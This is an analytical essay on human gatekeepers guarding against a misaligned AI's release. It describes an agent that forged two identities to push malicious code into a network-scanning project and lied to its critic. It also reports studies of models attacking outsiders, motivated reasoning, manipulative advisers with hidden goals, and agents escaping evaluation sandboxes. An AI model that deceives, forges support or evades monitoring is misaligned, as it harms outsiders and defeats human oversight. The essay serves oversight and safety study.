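Incentives can make the votes of those who stay less informative. Employees who own shares may gain from a successful launch, and an objector may lose influence, friends or a chance of promotion. Other incentives favour caution, since a disaster could ruin the company and everyone in it. But the rewards of a launch usually arrive soon and are easy to picture, while the disaster may never happen.

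Even moderate pressure to approve a release can make a wrong unanimous vote much more likely. In the earlier example, five gatekeepers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring a misaligned AI, so all five favour it once in 100,000 times. Suppose that those who privately recognise the danger still vote yes half the time, because pressure from colleagues and employers makes it too hard to refuse. Each gatekeeper then votes for release 55% of the time, and all five do so about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). An AI with a 5% chance of persuading everyone would raise the risk by about as much.

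The same may have happened to the ten gatekeepers before they vote. If three people left the team last year because they thought the AI was too dangerous, and three enthusiasts replaced them, a unanimous vote to release it leaves out three people who knew the AI and would have refused.

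## What can human gatekeepers guard against, and what can they not?

In July 2026, the maintainer of myNetwork, a small free program that scans computer networks, faced a decision much like the gatekeepers'. Anyone may propose a change to the program, but the change takes effect only if the maintainer approves it. An AI invented two users, one who proposed a change that hid malicious code and another who vouched for it. The maintainer refused the change.

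### A refusal that held

The AI was an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had set seven models a security puzzle, in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the puzzle 122 times, 43 of them with Mythos 5. To see the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone or told them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzle within the rules. In others, the agent broke the rules even though its instructions were correct.

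AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempt on myNetwork was the most serious.

Reuters (2026) traced the person who had raised the alarm, a computer science student in Texas named Sinan Can Demir. He had noticed the malicious code while looking for projects to contribute to, and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless and used its second false identity, an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, to support the claim. Demir said these arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning, and the maintainer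 then rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI found no evidence that the incident harmed anyone.

One person's refusal was therefore enough to stop a capable AI that was willing to lie. The ten gatekeepers have the advantage of knowing they are dealing with an AI, whereas Demir took the agent for a human hacker. They can also block the release by doing nothing, just as the maintainer could keep the code out.

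But the case is weaker evidence for a lone gatekeeper than it first appears. We don't know what the maintainer would have done without Demir's warning, and Reuters could not reach the maintainer. The facts were also unusually easy to check. AISI reports that a member of the public opened the suspect code in an isolated environment built for the purpose. The ten have no equivalent way to examine an AI's intentions. AISI concluded that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded and only "human vigilance" stopped them.

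The incident also shows that an AI can forge support. Demir saw two people disagree with him, but a single agent was writing for both. Like the actors in Asch's experiments, the two accounts only looked like independent judges. A second account adds no evidence if the same AI controls it, because it would call the code safe whether or not it was. Ten people who meet in one room can be sure that each of them is a separate person. But they will also hear from outside experts, doctors and colleagues elsewhere, and much of that will come in writing, which an AI could forge.

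*The AGI Containment Problem* warned in 2016 that AI systems might put pressure on people. A 2017 sequel, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, included social engineering (tricking people into helping with an attack) among the threats that containment software should protect against. In July, the agent put pressure on strangers who had never agreed to act as gatekeepers.

AISI later tested whether other models would do the same by putting eight models through 100 simulated scenarios (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four others did so in 0.3% to 8% of theirs, and two never did. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it said the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's newer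 models almost never attacked, but they also suspected far more often that researchers were testing their alignment, so the investigators couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

### A second AI that gives warnings

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had already tested a more systematic version of Demir's decision to ask another AI. In *LLM Wardens*, they recruited 120 people online to make four decisions each with help from an AI adviser. In two of the four, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal and tried to manipulate the participant. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden couldn't see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages.

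The manipulative adviser got its way 65.4% of the time when there was no warden and 30.4% of the time when there was one.

| Decision | What the manipulative adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Investing money | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |
| Setting up a website | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 |
| Pitching a strategy to a board | The bolder plan, despite less promising data | 38 |
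| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 |

The drop in the hiring task could be due to chance. Some participants would probably have chosen badly even without manipulation, so the difference the warden made is more informative than the 65.4% figure.

The website task is the closest to the gatekeepers' decision, because the participant had to decide whether to lift a restriction on an AI. When the adviser was honest and had a good reason to ask for access, people with a warden were less willing to grant it in full. But they seldom refused outright, and usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the files the adviser needed. The ten might do well to answer their AI's requests the same way.

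The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. Such mistakes would delay a team with a safe AI.

A warning is therefore a reason to look again, but not proof of manipulation. When Wachowiak and colleagues ran similar conversations between AIs, the warden issued a little over twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative advisers as about honest ones. If the ten had a warden like this and treated manipulation as a sign of misalignment, one high-risk warning would lower their estimate of the probability that the AI is safe from 30% to about 18%.

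The warden doesn't have to be as capable as the AI it guards against, which is encouraging for a team whose AI is the most capable there is. In the conversations between AIs, the manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the AI it was protecting, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. But these were all ordinary commercial models, and a superhuman AI might be much further ahead of any warden the team could find.

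The 120 participants also differed greatly from a team guarding an AI. They were about 30 years old on average, earned a standard online wage, and had conversations of 9 to 11 turns. They had no expertise in the system they were talking to and faced nothing like a catastrophe. The researchers are also unsure how much the warden's advice helped people and how much its presence simply made them more careful.

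If all ten gatekeepers relied on the same warden, anything it missed would become a shared error. In the earlier example, the AI had a 5% chance of persuading everyone, which would fall to about 2.3% if a warden reduced it by the same proportion as in the experiment. One gatekeeper whom the AI couldn't reach reduced the risk of a wrong release more, to 0.5%.

### Safeguards for the people who decide

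Evidence for the other safeguards is mostly indirect, because it comes from experiments and incidents that involved no decision about releasing an AI.

Unanimity is least useful when one argument wins over the whole team, and keeping some gatekeepers apart from the people who talk to the AI protects against this. The main support for separation is the calculation above, though Demir's experience also fits, since he began to doubt himself only after reading the agent's replies. But it would be a mistake to cut off all ten, because people who have worked with an AI for months may sense a problem that no test reveals, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the GPT-4o update. Seven could work with the AI as usual while three saw only test results and their colleagues' doubts, and never the AI's arguments for release.

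Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages stops it from making more claims than anyone can check. But Hackenburg and colleagues' handicapped AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters, and short messages make an AI much less useful. The team could instead apply the limit only to what the AI writes about itself. For example, it might let the AI write 300 pages about a drug but only one page a month about its own release. This rule would be hard to enforce, because an honest estimate of how many lives the drug could save is also an argument for letting the AI make the drug.

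If the team fixes its criteria for release beforehand, nobody can quietly lower the standard once the results arrive, or start asking the doubters for proof, as happened before the Challenger launch. A fixed rule also means the gatekeeper doesn't have to argue each case. In *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected*, Moth describes an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used graphing program, and claimed it would make some operations 36% faster. The project requires a human to understand all contributed code, so the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal within 40 minutes. He didn't have to decide whether the claim was true, though if it was, the project lost a small improvement by following the rule.

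The greater danger is that the ten write their criteria before they know what to look for. An AI might pass every test on the list and still do something that worries one of them. A failed test should therefore block release, but passing every test should only allow the team to vote. They could also make the criteria easier to tighten than to relax, for example by letting any member add a test but requiring all ten to agree to remove one. A member determined to prevent release could then keep adding tests, so the team would also need to limit new ones.

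A waiting period protects against changes of mind that don't last. The fading effects in the persuasion experiments support waiting, but don't show whether a week would be enough. SoundLogic's later regret in the AI-box games suggests that a short wait sometimes helps. The ten could hold two votes a month apart and release the AI only if both were unanimous. They would have to keep the AI from arguing for release between the votes, or it could renew its influence. This would delay release by a month, which matters most if a dangerous rival is close. Waiting won't protect them from a bad argument that still seems good at the second vote.

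Outside reviewers can find mistakes that everyone inside has missed, and they have less to gain from a launch. Preparing for their review can also expose mistakes, as it did at Anthropic. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found the three incidents of unauthorised access described earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, when they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

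Outside review adds risk, because every organisation that receives the AI is another place where containment can fail. AISI was an outside evaluator when Mythos 5 targeted myNetwork, and the four other incidents took place in tests built by a different evaluator. The ten could give reviewers the records instead of the AI, but the reviewers could then examine only what the team had thought to record. Reviewers may also share the team's errors. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the Mythos 5 incident, and both found that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. They had studied the same records and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

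Confirming people's identities protects against forged support. The evidence for this is direct, because false identities made an honest person doubt himself. The check is easy for a small team, since somebody can go and meet an expert who writes in favour of release. The main drawback is that people who would speak only anonymously, such as an employee afraid of being fired, may say nothing.

The team can avoid much of this drawback by treating warnings differently from endorsements. Anyone could examine the code Demir had warned about, so it didn't matter who he was. An endorsement such as "I have studied this system and I trust it" is only as reliable as the person who makes it. The ten could therefore consider a warning from anybody but count support only from people whose identity they have confirmed. That would tilt the evidence towards caution, which they should allow for when weighing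 the two sides. Even a confirmed identity shows only who sent a message, and a real doctor may sincerely pass on an argument that came from the AI.

### Persuasion that looks like good evidence

These safeguards are much less useful if the AI's case for release rests on true, impressive results. As we saw earlier, even a hundred working cures would be weak evidence about an AI's aims. But a warden would have nothing to warn about, and waiting a month wouldn't weaken the case, since the cures would still be real.

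An AI's answers about its own conduct can also be better than the conduct itself. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the myNetwork incident in a simulation, with up to 16 changes to the model's record of its earlier work. These changes suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it became much more likely to say that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. When they let it continue its task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 changes. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

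Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would do harm. For some of them, the result depended on how the researchers worded the question. If a gatekeeper asks an AI whether it would harm people, the answer may therefore be correct and thoughtful but a poor guide to what the AI will do. The ten would learn more by watching how it behaves during long and difficult work.

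An AI's argument may also be wrong even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools. A human programmer who used such tools would have the same file, so the file was about equally likely whether the maintainer was real or simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they admit that this is hard to establish. A gatekeeper who looked only for signs of lying could easily miss such errors, so the team has to check the argument itself and should expect its mistakes to favour whatever the AI is trying to do.

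### Access that nobody calls a release

The ten could give their AI much of what they meant by release without voting on it. Suppose they let it read medical journals online in January. In March it starts ordering laboratory supplies, and a person approves each order. By May that person is approving fifty orders at a time. In July the team stops checking orders below $1,000, and in September the team lets the AI hire outside laboratories to run experiments. Each step is small and has a good reason, so nobody calls for a vote. By then the AI is spending money and directing strangers without supervision.

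A permission can also become more dangerous without anyone changing it. AISI had routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it didn't reconsider that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to saying that the agents went "rogue" because this can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible.

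The ten could follow its example by listing everything the AI may do and letting each permission lapse after a few months unless they renew it. Each more capable version of the AI would start again with no permissions. But if ten people must regularly review hundreds of permissions, they will soon start approving them without much thought, just as Anthropic's reviewers came to dismiss real warnings as false alarms. The team should probably save its unanimous vote for permissions that let the AI affect the outside world without a person approving each action.

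### Pressure from outside the team

A team can resist its AI's persuasion and still lose control of the decision to release it. The company's owners can replace a gatekeeper who refuses, and a government could order the team to release the AI or hand it over. Users can also demand access, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The safeguards above would do little about this because they only protect the gatekeepers' judgment, and these pressures act on their authority.

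An AI with access to the public might add to this pressure. Within hours of Shambaugh's refusal, according to Moth, the agent published a blog post attacking him for gatekeeping. A contained AI couldn't do this, but it may not need to. If its cures have become famous, patients and their families will argue for its release on their own, and some of their arguments will be good. The ten can't dismiss these people as victims of manipulation. The ten can ask in advance for protection, such as contracts that prevent the company from firing a gatekeeper over a vote, though these would also protect a gatekeeper who was stubborn and wrong.

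### Systems that act without asking

A gatekeeper can stop an AI only from doing things that require permission. The maintainer of myNetwork could refuse the code, but nobody had a chance to refuse the false identities the agent created or the messages it sent to strangers, because it didn't have to ask anyone first. In the same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, though no human had decided to let them out.

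Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents had different causes. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and OpenAI's agents had found their own way out. He thought their common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

AISI's experience supports him. The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28, and no one was watching the agents work. The institute discovered the actions only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its systems. Once staff knew, they stopped every run within an hour. The ten will need monitoring of this kind, and a way to shut their AI down quickly, for as long as they contain it. Otherwise they could vote unanimously against release and then find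 that the AI had already been acting in the world for days.
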